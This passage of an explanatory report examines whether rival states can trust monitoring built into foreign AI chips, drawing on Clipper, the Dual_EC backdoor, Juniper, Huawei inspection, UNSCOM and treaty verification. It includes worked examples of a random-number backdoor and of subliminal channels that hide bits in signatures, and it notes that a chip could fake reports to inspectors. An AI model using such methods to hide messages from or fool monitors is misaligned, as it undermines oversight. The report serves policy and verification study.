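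Foreign governments may not do much in response either. Swissinfo reports that the states whose messages the agencies had read were particularly quiet after the 2020 revelations, because complaining would have meant admitting their own negligence.

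## Could inspection or certification show that a chip is clean?

A buyer can learn from the law what a vendor's government might demand, but someone has to examine the product to find out what the vendor has built. Since 1993, outside experts have closely examined at least three distrusted products and left a public record: an American encryption chip, a federal standard for generating random numbers, and Huawei's telecoms equipment.

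### Clipper's secret cipher

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced a voluntary scheme for encrypting telephone calls, according to the American computing society ACM (1994). It used a chip called Clipper, which the NSA had designed to keep out every eavesdropper except the American government. Each chip had its own secret key, and two agencies each held part of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent an extra block of data containing the key for that call, which officials could unlock once both agencies had handed over their parts.

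The government had announced that Clipper had a backdoor, so nobody had to search for one. People worried instead about its cipher, Skipjack, which the NSA kept secret. To reassure them, the government invited five outside experts to examine it. In the *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), the five found no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher by a shortcut, and calculated that trying all 2^80 keys would remain impractical for 30 to 40 years.

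The experts met for three days in June and three in July, and worked separately in between. Skipjack's designer explained the whole algorithm to them. They ran some tests of their own on an NSA computer, with help from NSA programmers. But they acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many years of work, so they concentrated on reviewing how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. Their verdict therefore rested largely on the work of the NSA's own evaluators, and offered little reassurance to anyone who distrusted the agency.

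The verdict has held up fairly well. The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, and *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) appeared a day later. Within a year, members of that group had found an attack on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds. That left a smaller safety margin than the 1993 review suggested, but nobody has published an attack on the full cipher that is faster than trying every key. A foreign buyer in 1993 could not have checked any of this. The government intended Clipper products to be freely exportable, as Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, but it classified the algorithm and barred foreign nationals from seeing it.

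A flaw turned up in the rest of the system, which the experts had put off to a later report. In April 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, was experimenting with a card the NSA had given him that contained a closely related chip. The chips would decrypt a message only if it came with a block of access data that looked valid. Blaze found that this check was too weak. A user could make a false block that other chips would accept but officials could not use, and so encrypt messages with the NSA's cipher without giving the government access.

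*Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from the US standards agency NIST, pointed out that the trick exposed nobody's messages and was too slow for ordinary telephone calls. It added that the designers had known a determined user could defeat the government's access. These points seem fair, but they mean Clipper served its users better than it served the government. A monitored AI chip could likewise satisfy its owner's experts and still let the owner fake the reports a foreign inspector relies on.

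Clipper also failed commercially. Only AT&T built a full product around it, a telephone attachment that cost more than $1,000. AT&T had planned to sell the device with ordinary encryption, but switched to Clipper after the government promised to buy a large number.

### The two points in Dual_EC

Dual_EC, another NSA design, was a method of generating random numbers that NIST made a federal standard in 2006. Computers use random numbers as secret keys. A generator uses a small amount of true randomness to set a secret number called its *state*, then calculates its output from the state. Some of the output becomes keys, and some is sent openly, for example in the messages two computers exchange before they encrypt a connection. The generator is safe only if an eavesdropper can't work out the state from the openly sent output.

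Dual_EC works with points on an *elliptic curve*, which is a set of number pairs (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation. A rule for adding two points gives another point on the curve. Adding s copies of a point Q gives the point sQ. Computing sQ is quick even if s has nearly 80 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to recover such an s from Q and sQ.

The standard specifies two public points, P and Q. When the state is s, the generator does two things:

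- It outputs the x-coordinate of sQ.
- It replaces the state with the x-coordinate of sP.

Suppose somebody knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person sees an output, uses the curve's equation to recover the point sQ, and multiplies it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so a single output is enough to predict all the later ones.

The method can be shown on a tiny curve, y² = x³ + 2x + 2, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. If Q is (5, 1) and d is 3, then P is 3Q, or (10, 6). If the state is 2, the output is 6, because 2Q is (6, 3), and the next state is 16, because 2P is (16, 13). An eavesdropper who sees the 6 finds the point (6, 3), multiplies it by 3 to get (16, 13), and so learns that the state is now 16 and can calculate the next two outputs, 10 and 0. The only other point with an x-coordinate of 6, (6, 14), also gives an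 x-coordinate of 16 when multiplied by 3.

The real generator uses 256-bit numbers and drops the first 16 bits of each output. This hardly slows an attacker who knows d, because 16 missing bits leave only 65,536 possibilities to try (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, *Dual EC*, 2015).

### A warning that changed little

Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, described the problem at a conference in August 2007 in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They replaced Q with a point of their own for which they knew the secret number. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They said they did not know how the official Q had been chosen and were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. Schneier brought the warning to a wider public that November in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*

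The mathematics proves that d exists, but not that anybody kept it. An honest designer could have removed the doubt by deriving Q openly, using a method that left nobody knowing d. In October 2004, NIST's John Kelsey asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual_EC at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public half of a key whose private half was random. He added that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating Q openly and that he was not allowed to discuss it in public.

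NIST kept the standard in 2007 because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number. It had added instructions for users who wanted to generate their own points, but recommended against doing so. To win federal certification for Dual_EC, a product had to use the official points, which the critics distrusted.

In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had engineered the weakness, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. By then, dozens of certified products offered Dual_EC. It was the default generator in BSAFE, a widely used encryption library from the American company RSA Security. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. NIST advised against using Dual_EC in September 2013 and removed it from the draft revision of the standard in April 2014. The affair also led NIST to review how it develops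 cryptographic standards.

In 2014, Richard George, a former NSA official, said the agency wanted Dual_EC for its own use and assumed that nobody else would adopt anything so slow. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the NSA paying RSA to make Dual_EC the default. Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency holds d, but the circumstantial evidence is strong.

Bernstein and colleagues also describe an experiment that shows how little certification had checked. The researchers put their own points into several commercial encryption libraries and attacked the connections. With one version of BSAFE, a small cluster of computers recovered the random number generator's internal state in about two seconds. Most of the others took between one and three hours. A version of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, had passed certification even though it did not work with Dual_EC at all and failed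 its self-test every time.

### Someone changes Juniper's constant

Juniper Networks, an American company, added Dual_EC to the software of its NetScreen security devices in 2008, though its engineers already knew about the suspected backdoor. According to a news report reposted on BreachExchange, a security mailing list, an unnamed former intelligence official and three unnamed Juniper employees said the US Defense Department, a major customer, had insisted on Dual_EC.

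Juniper used its own Q instead of the official one and meant to pass Dual_EC's output through a second generator, which would have hidden the numbers an attacker needed. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) shows that the second generator never ran because two parts of the program shared a counter. One part set the counter to 32, and the second generator worked only while it was below 32. The devices therefore sent out raw Dual_EC output. The laboratory that certified them missed this, as did several experienced researchers who looked for a bug in that routine.

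In 2012 an intruder with access to Juniper's source code replaced Juniper's Q with another point. The change altered only a few constants, including the expected answer to a self-test. For more than three years, Juniper's official updates delivered the intruder's constant to customers. The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021) reports that these customers included telephone companies and US military agencies. Juniper found the unauthorised code in December 2015. Its first repair restored the old Q but left Dual_EC in place.

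Nobody has publicly established who the intruders were. CPO Magazine mentions suspicions that the Chinese government backed them, but it is not a strong source on this because it also attributes the devices to RSA. If the suspicion is right, a rival state took over an opening that the NSA had helped to create.

No test of the output could have found the substitution, because the altered devices' numbers looked as random as before to anyone who did not know the secret. The rigged cipher machines had similarly passed the usual statistical tests. Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed a constant of their own, and decrypted its connections from recorded traffic alone.

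### Reading Huawei's source code

Inspectors in Britain had far more access than Juniper's customers did. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, but the staff held British security clearances, worked under the guidance of the codebreaking agency GCHQ, and could read Huawei's source code. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government then created an oversight board chaired by a senior GCHQ official, and outside auditors checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering.

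The board's early reports were reassuring. In 2018, however, it said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. In 2019 it repeated this and complained that Huawei had made no material progress.

The inspectors could not prove that the code they read was the code running in British networks. Engineers write source code, which a program called a compiler translates into instructions for a machine. If inspectors compile the source themselves and get a file identical to the installed one, they know that the installed software came from that source. Huawei's process was so untidy that the files did not match. The mismatch might have been harmless, but it could also have concealed a different version of the software.

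The code was also poor. One version of Huawei's software for mobile base stations contained 70 complete copies of four different editions of OpenSSL, some old enough to have well-known flaws. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises the public and industry, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. That judgement may well be correct, but it could not rule out a deliberate flaw among the accidental ones. The agencies behind Crypto AG had wanted the weaknesses they built in to look like ordinary mistakes.

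After these findings came out, the government at first chose to restrict Huawei rather than ban it. In January 2020 it decided to keep the company out of the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and limit it to 35 percent of the rest. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The National Cyber Security Centre then advised that it could no longer be confident in the security of future equipment, because Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts. In July the government told telephone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The technical advice was probably not the only reason, since Washington and many of the government's own members of parliament had been pressing for a ban.

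After ten years of inspection, Britain had not found a Chinese backdoor but could not rule one out. The centre still found hundreds of flaws that the telephone companies could then deal with, and it gave ministers a more realistic picture of the risk than Huawei's assurances or American warnings did.

### What it takes to inspect a chip

HCSEC mostly examined software, which inspectors can copy and search. An accelerator's circuits are harder to read. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses a proposed security block that would meter a chip's use with fewer than 40,000 transistors. That is about one two-millionth of the H100's total, and a circuit that only had to disable something could be smaller.

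To see every transistor, a laboratory has to destroy the chip. Technicians strip off its layers, photograph each with an electron microscope, and use software to combine the pictures and trace the circuits. The H100 measures about 814 square millimetres. If each pixel covered a square five nanometres across, a single layer would need about 33 trillion pixels. A microscope recording 10 million pixels a second would need 38 days to photograph that layer, and the chip has more than a dozen. A government could speed this up by buying more microscopes, so a full inspection is slow and expensive but possible in principle.

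Imaging can work very well when inspectors have the original design. In a 2023 experiment, Endres Puschner and colleagues simulated tampering with four chips by making small changes to the design files rather than the chips. A separate team then looked for the differences by comparing the altered files with electron-microscope images of the genuine chips. The team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million small circuit elements, few enough for people to check by hand. All three misses were on the most advanced of the four chips, which was made with 28-nanometre technology, several generations older than the H100's.

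But that experiment dealt with a dishonest factory, while a foreign buyer of Nvidia's chips worries about the designer. The comparison shows only whether somebody altered the chip after the designer finished it. A hidden function in the design files would also appear in the images, so the two would match. The buyer is also unlikely to have the files, which are among Nvidia's most valuable secrets. Open hardware, whose designs anyone can read, would give inspectors access to the files, but they would still have to understand them.

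Some changes to a chip barely show up in pictures. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a manufacturer could weaken a random-number generator by altering the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without adding or moving any circuits. The weakened generator would still pass its built-in tests. Other researchers soon found a way to make these changes visible under an electron microscope, but inspectors would use that method only if they were looking for such changes.

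In 2025 engineers at the University of Missouri reported that a language model had detected hidden circuits planted in standard test designs with up to 97 percent accuracy. This might help a company check components from its suppliers, but it requires the design files and may not work as well on a circuit that a capable intelligence service has worked hard to disguise. False alarms would also be a burden. If 3 percent of harmless circuits looked suspicious, a design with 10,000 of them would produce 300 to investigate.

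X-rays can avoid some of the stripping. In 2024 a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used them to image part of a modern commercial processor at a resolution of about four nanometres. But the part was only a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and the team had to cut it out of the chip first.

### The chips that nobody opened

Because imaging destroys the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose a vendor has rigged 100 chips in a shipment of 10,000. If inspectors choose 50 at random, they have about a 39 percent chance of picking at least one rigged chip. They would need to destroy roughly 300 to raise that to 95 percent. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $9 million, excluding laboratory fees. If the vendor has rigged every chip, examining one is enough, provided the laboratory recognises the modification.

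The buyer also has to choose which chips are tested. If the vendor chooses, it can send the laboratory clean ones, as Crypto AG could have done with its secure versions.

An inspector also has to consider what firmware could do with ordinary circuits. Ansari notes that H100s already contain counters for arithmetic operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips. Engineers put them there for debugging, and firmware can read them. An inspector could learn very little from photographs of the counters about who receives the numbers, because that depends on software the vendor could replace a month later. A replacement can itself be compromised, as in the Juniper case, where the customers who kept their devices up to date in 2012 were the ones who received the intruder's constant.

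Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, so that interference leaves traces even if nothing can prevent it. This is a more realistic goal for an inspector who suspects the owner of breaking a seal, but it does not help an owner who suspects that the chip had an unwanted function before it was sealed.

### How much should a passed test reassure?

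The value of a test depends on how often a rigged product would pass it. If a buyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a product is rigged, a denial like Nvidia's should leave that estimate at about 10 percent, because honest and dishonest vendors would both issue one.

Suppose that clean products pass a laboratory test 99 percent of the time and rigged ones pass 60 percent of the time. Then 891 of the 900 clean products pass, and so do 60 of the 100 rigged ones. A product that passes therefore has a 60 in 951 chance of being rigged, or about 6 percent. The buyer has good reason to worry a little less, but not to stop worrying. Failure is much more informative. Only 9 clean products fail, compared with 40 rigged ones, so a product that fails is rigged about 82 percent of the time.

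| Evidence | Clean products that pass | Rigged products that pass | Chance that a product which passes is rigged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| A mediocre test | 99% | 60% | 6.3% |
| A strong test | 99% | 5% | 0.6% |

These percentages are invented, and in practice nobody knows the most important one, the share of rigged products that would pass. Juniper's altered devices would have passed tests of their output as often as unaltered ones, so passing gave no more evidence than a denial. Comparing detailed images of a chip with trusted design files might come close to the strong test, but only for changes made after the design was finished.

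Passing a second test would lower the chance that a product is rigged only from 6 percent to about 4, even if the second laboratory used a different method that missed rigged products independently of the first. If both laboratories used the same method and overlooked the same trick, the chance would stay at 6 percent. Skipjack's reviewers faced a similar problem, since much of their confidence came from work the NSA had already done.

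A later update can cancel all the reassurance from a test. Suppose the product passes the mediocre test, but the buyer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that an update will add a backdoor to a clean product. The total chance of a rigged product rises from about 6 percent to about 11 percent, slightly higher than before the test. The buyer could insist on examining each update before installing it, but would have to keep running the old version in the meantime, with any security flaws the update was meant to fix.

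## How have rival states come to trust or distrust each other's monitoring instruments?

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), did much of the checking and depended on equipment and specialists that governments lent it. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used this help as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

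### Antennas in the relay stations

Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post on 6 January that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, believed he had convincing evidence that UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had helped American eavesdroppers. Officials told Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, that the United States had received intelligence from the inspectors, but only as a by-product of their work. They denied that the inspectors and the United States had cooperated to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

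The next day, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that inspectors had secretly installed equipment in Iraq, and that for nearly three years the United States had used it from time to time to monitor the coded radio messages of Saddam's closest security forces. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation and had a reason for it, since the same forces were hiding weapons from the inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association, the Americans gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the intelligence relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

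The second operation is closer to what buyers of foreign chips fear. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and at first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, a chain of radio relay stations carried the pictures to Baghdad. Gellman (1999) reported that the Americans who built and maintained these stations were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in them to intercept microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Such links use narrow beams from hilltop to hilltop, which aircraft and satellites have trouble picking up. An American official said the United States had wanted access that did not depend on a multinational body. Washington told Duelfer about the operation, but not Butler or his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus.

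Gellman relied on classified documents and anonymous officials. Ekeus did not believe the story. He said Iraqi counterintelligence agents were taking the relay stations apart "all the time" and would have noticed anything that didn't belong there. But the official denials became weaker. In January a senior official had said that everyone the United States placed in UNSCOM worked for UNSCOM, but after the March report government spokesmen would not repeat this. The State Department's James Rubin would neither confirm nor deny the spying, and CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman who said only that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM. The report is probably right, though no government has published proof.

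Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who had led UNSCOM's investigations of Iraqi concealment, made broader accusations. He said in February 1999 that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992. In an interview for PBS's *Spying on Saddam*, he said CIA infiltration had undermined the mission, as had a lack of support from Washington and the Security Council. Ritter knew the organisation well, but he had resigned from it in protest a few months earlier.

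UNSCOM had already left Iraq when the reports appeared, having withdrawn in December 1998 just before American and British air strikes, but the reports made it harder for inspectors to return. Iraq had long claimed that the inspectors were spies, and it could now cite the Washington Post as support. In late March 1999, a UN panel recommended that future inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they also wanted more intrusive monitoring. Iraq refused to readmit UNSCOM, while Russia, China and France insisted on a new agency, the Jamestown Foundation reported. The Security Council created one in December 1999. *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (Ritter, 2000) noted that six months later the agency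 had still not carried out an inspection. Inspectors did not return until November 2002.

Nothing in Gellman's report suggests that the Americans interfered with the video. The inspectors could have had genuine pictures from a system that was also spying on Iraq.

### Messages that both sides can read

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had been working on this problem since about 1970. Its researchers wanted to put instruments on a rival state's territory to check that it was obeying a nuclear treaty. In arms control, the state being monitored is called the *host*, and the party that relies on the instrument's data is called the *inspector*. The inspector has to know that the host has not forged the data, and the host has to know that the instrument is sending nothing else.

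One of the instruments was a seismometer for detecting underground nuclear tests. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes how engineers would seal it in a steel tube, lower it into a drilled hole and fill the hole with concrete. Digging it up would shake the ground, and the seismometer would record the shaking. The data still had to travel through the host country to reach the inspector.

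Encrypting the data would satisfy the inspector. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985) gives the example of a message with 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros. The instrument encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. If the host alters the encrypted message or invents one, there is only a 1 in 65,536 chance that the inspector will find 16 zeros at the end after decrypting it.

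Gustavus Simmons, who worked on cryptography at Sandia, saw that a host state would object to a sealed foreign instrument sending home messages the host could not read, since they might contain anything the instrument could detect. The inspector could hand over the key after each message, but by then any secret would have left the country. If the host had the key beforehand, it could forge reports, because an ordinary cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt.

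Public-key cryptography solved this with two keys. The instrument encrypts with a secret key, and the host has a second key that only decrypts. The host can read each message before forwarding it but cannot produce a convincing forgery. A modern system would usually send the readings unencrypted with a digital signature, a number that only the holder of the secret key can calculate and that anyone with the public key can check.

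Somebody still had to create the secret key, and if officials of the inspecting state had a copy, they could forge evidence of a violation. They could also disown a genuine report that embarrassed them by claiming that a defector had taken the key and forged the report. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the designers therefore had the instrument generate the key itself after both sides had sealed the instrument.

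Simmons later extended the idea to disputes put before third countries. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), he proposed chaining together several authentication systems, one from each party. No party could forge a record without the help of all the others, and each had to trust only the part it had supplied. Anyone could read the data. He called this a complete technical solution, but it assumes that the instrument measures correctly and that any cheating happens to the data afterwards. Signing a seismic reading would not help, for example, if the host had muffled the explosion.

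### What a signature can hide

Simmons also found a flaw in the use of signatures. Many signature methods include a random number, so a single message can have several valid signatures. The host checks that the signature is valid but cannot control which one the instrument uses. If there are *k* valid signatures, the choice can carry log₂ *k* hidden bits. Simmons called this a *subliminal channel*.

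One of his examples used a signature method that Taher ElGamal had just invented. It works with very large numbers, but small ones show the principle. A signature on the message *m* consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*. Suppose the public rule is that a signature is valid if 8ˣ × xʸ and 2ᵐ leave the same remainder when divided by 11. For the message 5, that remainder is 10, because 2⁵ is 32. The signer has four random numbers to choose from, and they produce these signatures:

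| Random number | *x* | *y* | Hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 00 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 01 |
| 7 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 11 |

All four are valid. The host reads the message, sees a 5, checks the signature and forwards it. But if the inspector and the instrument already share the last column, the inspector receives two more bits. Simmons found that with numbers of realistic size, the hidden message could be as long as the open one. Detecting it without the secret key would be as hard as breaking the signature method.

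Simmons had come across the problem in a plan for counting missiles. In 1978, according to his *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the number of missiles as 100. Trucks would move the missiles at random, sometimes driving empty, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000 silos.

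The Soviet Union could not have established the number of missiles by asking to inspect a few silos. In 20 silos chosen at random, it would expect to find two missiles if the Americans had complied. If they had cheated and deployed 200, it would still find two or fewer about one time in five.

The plan instead was to put a sealed Soviet sensor in every silo. Each sensor would report whether a missile was present, sign this one-bit answer and send it to Moscow through an American station. If no more than 100 sensors reported a missile, the Americans were keeping their promise. The Soviets would build the part that signed the messages, since they had no reason to trust an American one.

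Ten hidden bits in a sensor's signature would have defeated this scheme, because ten bits can encode 1,024 different numbers, enough to identify each of the 1,000 silos. A sensor programmed with its silo's number could have generated signatures by trial and error until ten agreed bits matched that number. A rigged AI chip could leak a secret key the same way. Moscow would then have had to target only 100 silos instead of 1,000.

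According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the other experts had already approved the plan by the time it reached Sandia, which was to help with the hardware. The NSA told Simmons that his trick was possible in theory but easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the plan, which Simmons attributed to its cost. Some of the background may be wrong, since Simmons could no longer follow all his old notes when he wrote his account. One reader of the blog suspected that he had confused Minuteman with the newer MX missile, though the mathematics does not depend on which missile it was.

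The NSA had a point, because the flaw can be fixed. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a signature method that uses no random number, so each message has exactly one valid signature and the sensor cannot hide information in its choice of signature. The host would also have to watch for other hidden signals. For example, a sensor could hide one bit by sending its report a second early or late. Since the messages pass through the host's own station, the host can remove this signal by holding them and forwarding them at fixed times.

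### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

The silo sensors only had to detect a missile. A treaty to dismantle warheads would be harder to check, because the host country could hand over fakes and keep the real ones. An inspector with a good radiation detector could tell the difference but would also learn how the warhead works. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) reports that fear of such leaks has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

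The usual answer is an *information barrier*, electronics or software between the detector and the inspector that keeps the secret measurements hidden and shows only whether the object passed. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes barriers of this kind for checking that an object has certain properties expected of a warhead. Because the host might build a fake with those properties, it is better to compare the object with a known real warhead, called the template. To get a real one, inspectors could arrive unannounced at a launch site and pick a warhead at random from a missile on active duty. A host that wanted to plant a fake template would have to put fakes on missiles it might need to fire.

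An information barrier also shifts the distrust to the device itself. The inspector has to wonder whether the host has rigged the green light to come on whatever is being measured, and the host has to wonder whether the device is storing the measurements for the inspector to collect later.

Physicists have tried to avoid this by keeping the secret from ever reaching the detector. One method fires neutrons through the object and counts how many come out at different energies. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 absorb neutrons at different energies, so the counts depend on the object's composition. Before the measurement, the host places a foil in the beam without telling the inspector how much material the foil contains.

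Suppose that at one energy the real warhead lets 20 percent of the neutrons through and the foil lets 50 percent through. The inspector measures 10 percent. A warhead that let 25 percent through behind a 40 percent foil would give the same result, so the inspector can't work out the warhead's true figure. But if the next object behind the same foil gives 15 percent, it can't be the same as the first. The inspector also learns that the warhead lets at least 10 percent through, since no foil can add neutrons to the beam. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) accepts this kind of leak and aims to protect most of the useful information, though not necessarily all of it. How much a small leak matters depends partly on what the inspector already knew.

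*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports a test that combined such foils with an information barrier made of analogue electronics. The researchers compared pieces of uranium, not warheads. The system accepted genuine items of highly enriched uranium and, with high confidence, rejected a fake made of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. They chose analogue circuits partly because nobody can yet completely inspect the tiny parts of a modern digital chip, a problem that buyers of AI accelerators also face.

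### Who gets to open the box?

Both the host and the inspector want to examine the equipment. In *certification*, the host checks that the device is safe to use near a nuclear weapon and does not store or transmit secrets. In *authentication*, the inspector checks that the device works properly and that the host has not tampered with it.

The two conflict. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), certification gives the host an excellent chance to tamper, because it may have the device to itself and take it apart. New START, the American–Russian treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, dealt with this by scheduling the host's examination. An inspector that brought its own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days before an inspection. The host could spend eight hours examining the equipment and partly dismantling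 it, but the inspector had the right to be there. Between inspections, the equipment stayed in a building that the host controlled.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* suggests another answer, in which the inspector supplies *n* identical sets of equipment. The host takes *n* − 2 of them apart, destructively if it likes, and the two sides use the remaining two interchangeably. The host never has to open a device that will make a real measurement, so it has fewer chances to tamper with one. If it did alter one of the remaining two, the inspector might notice that their results differed.

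Suppose the inspector supplies ten sets and has hidden a transmitter in one. If the host picks two at random to leave closed and opens the other eight, there is a 20 percent chance that the rigged set stays closed. With 50 sets and two left closed, the chance falls to 4 percent. Rigging more sets makes discovery more likely. If two of the ten are rigged, the chance that the host opens neither is only 1 in 45. A government might still take a 20 percent chance if discovery would do it little harm, so the method works best when being caught would wreck a treaty the government wants to keep.

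A hidden transmitter can still be hard to recognise, which is why many of these designs use simple parts. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* predicts that this will get harder, because measuring warheads directly would require larger and more complicated systems than New START did.

Exercises have tested parts of these procedures. American and European organisations ran one called Letterpress, which covered the overall procedure and simple ways to show that nobody had tampered with an object on its way to dismantlement. But the participants were friendly countries, so the exercise could provide little evidence of how rivals would behave.

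### Instruments that rivals accepted

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada that August and in Kazakhstan in September. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and another in 1976 that covered peaceful explosions, but had ratified neither. The Reagan administration said it could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough from a distance.

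The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortened gave the size of the explosion. The host had reason to worry, because the cable could also pick up electrical signals that revealed something about the bomb's design. New rules in 1990 allowed the method for larger tests and let the host fit its own devices to the cable to interrupt signals unrelated to the explosion's size. Both treaties came into force that December.

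Better instruments were probably only part of the reason. Van der Vink and Paine, who studied the negotiations, argue that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainty of measuring explosions by seismometer because they wanted testing to continue. Both writers clearly disliked that position, but their argument is a useful warning that a government complaining about a monitoring instrument may really be objecting to the treaty. China's complaints about Nvidia's chips raise the same doubt, since Beijing also wanted to help its own chipmakers.

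Reciprocity made intrusive monitoring easier to accept. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the Americans monitored the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and the Soviets monitored a factory in Utah in return. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* describes the prototype of the American equipment. A government that rigged its equipment abroad had to expect the other side to do the same or expel its inspectors. Iraq, by contrast, had no inspectors in the United States, and it had accepted UNSCOM only after losing a war. Rubin similarly called Iraq a unique case because other arms control arrangements are voluntary.

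The instruments also had narrow purposes. Inspectors used New START's radiation detectors only to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear, not to measure warheads, so a correct reading revealed almost nothing. UNSCOM's relay stations had a much broader function. They were supposed to contain antennas and send radio signals, and American technicians kept returning to maintain them. If Gellman's sources were right, this may explain how Iraqi agents could repeatedly take the stations apart and still miss the eavesdropping equipment. Examining the stations was not enough, because Iraq also needed equipment simple enough to understand and some control over what the technicians did afterward.

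An instrument that both sides have accepted can fall out of use even if neither finds anything wrong with it. New START inspections, and the use of detectors in them, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and after Russia invaded Ukraine the two governments never resumed them.

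## What chip designs might let a state accept a rival's monitoring?

New START's inspectors used radiation detectors simple enough for both sides to check. An accelerator with 80 billion transistors can't be that simple, but the monitoring hardware could be much simpler than the computing hardware. Several proposals therefore put the monitoring in a separate component that both sides can study.

### A second processor beside the AI chip

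The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, present it as a substitute for the neutral referee that rival states would struggle to find. It would work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, along with a small *guarantee processor*.
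2. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can also read part of the chip's internal state.
3. The guarantee processor measures something, such as the number of operations in a training run, and signs the result with a secret key.
4. Guarantee processors on different chips check each other's signatures and combine their results.
5. The inspector receives only the combined claim.

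Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations, and a company uses 6 × 10^25 on 10,000 chips. Each guarantee processor counts about 6 × 10^21 operations, but the inspector learns only that the total was below the limit.

The enclosure protects the inspector, since an owner who extracted the secret key could sign false claims. If its sensors detect an intrusion, the device wipes the key and could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. To prevent this from becoming a kill switch, Petrie and colleagues would make the tamper response self-contained, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. False alarms would still be a risk for the owner.

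A flexHEG could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that passed a limit. The chip's owner, a group of states, or someone in between could set those rules. The guarantee processor might have to install an update about every three months, and would block the chip if none arrived.

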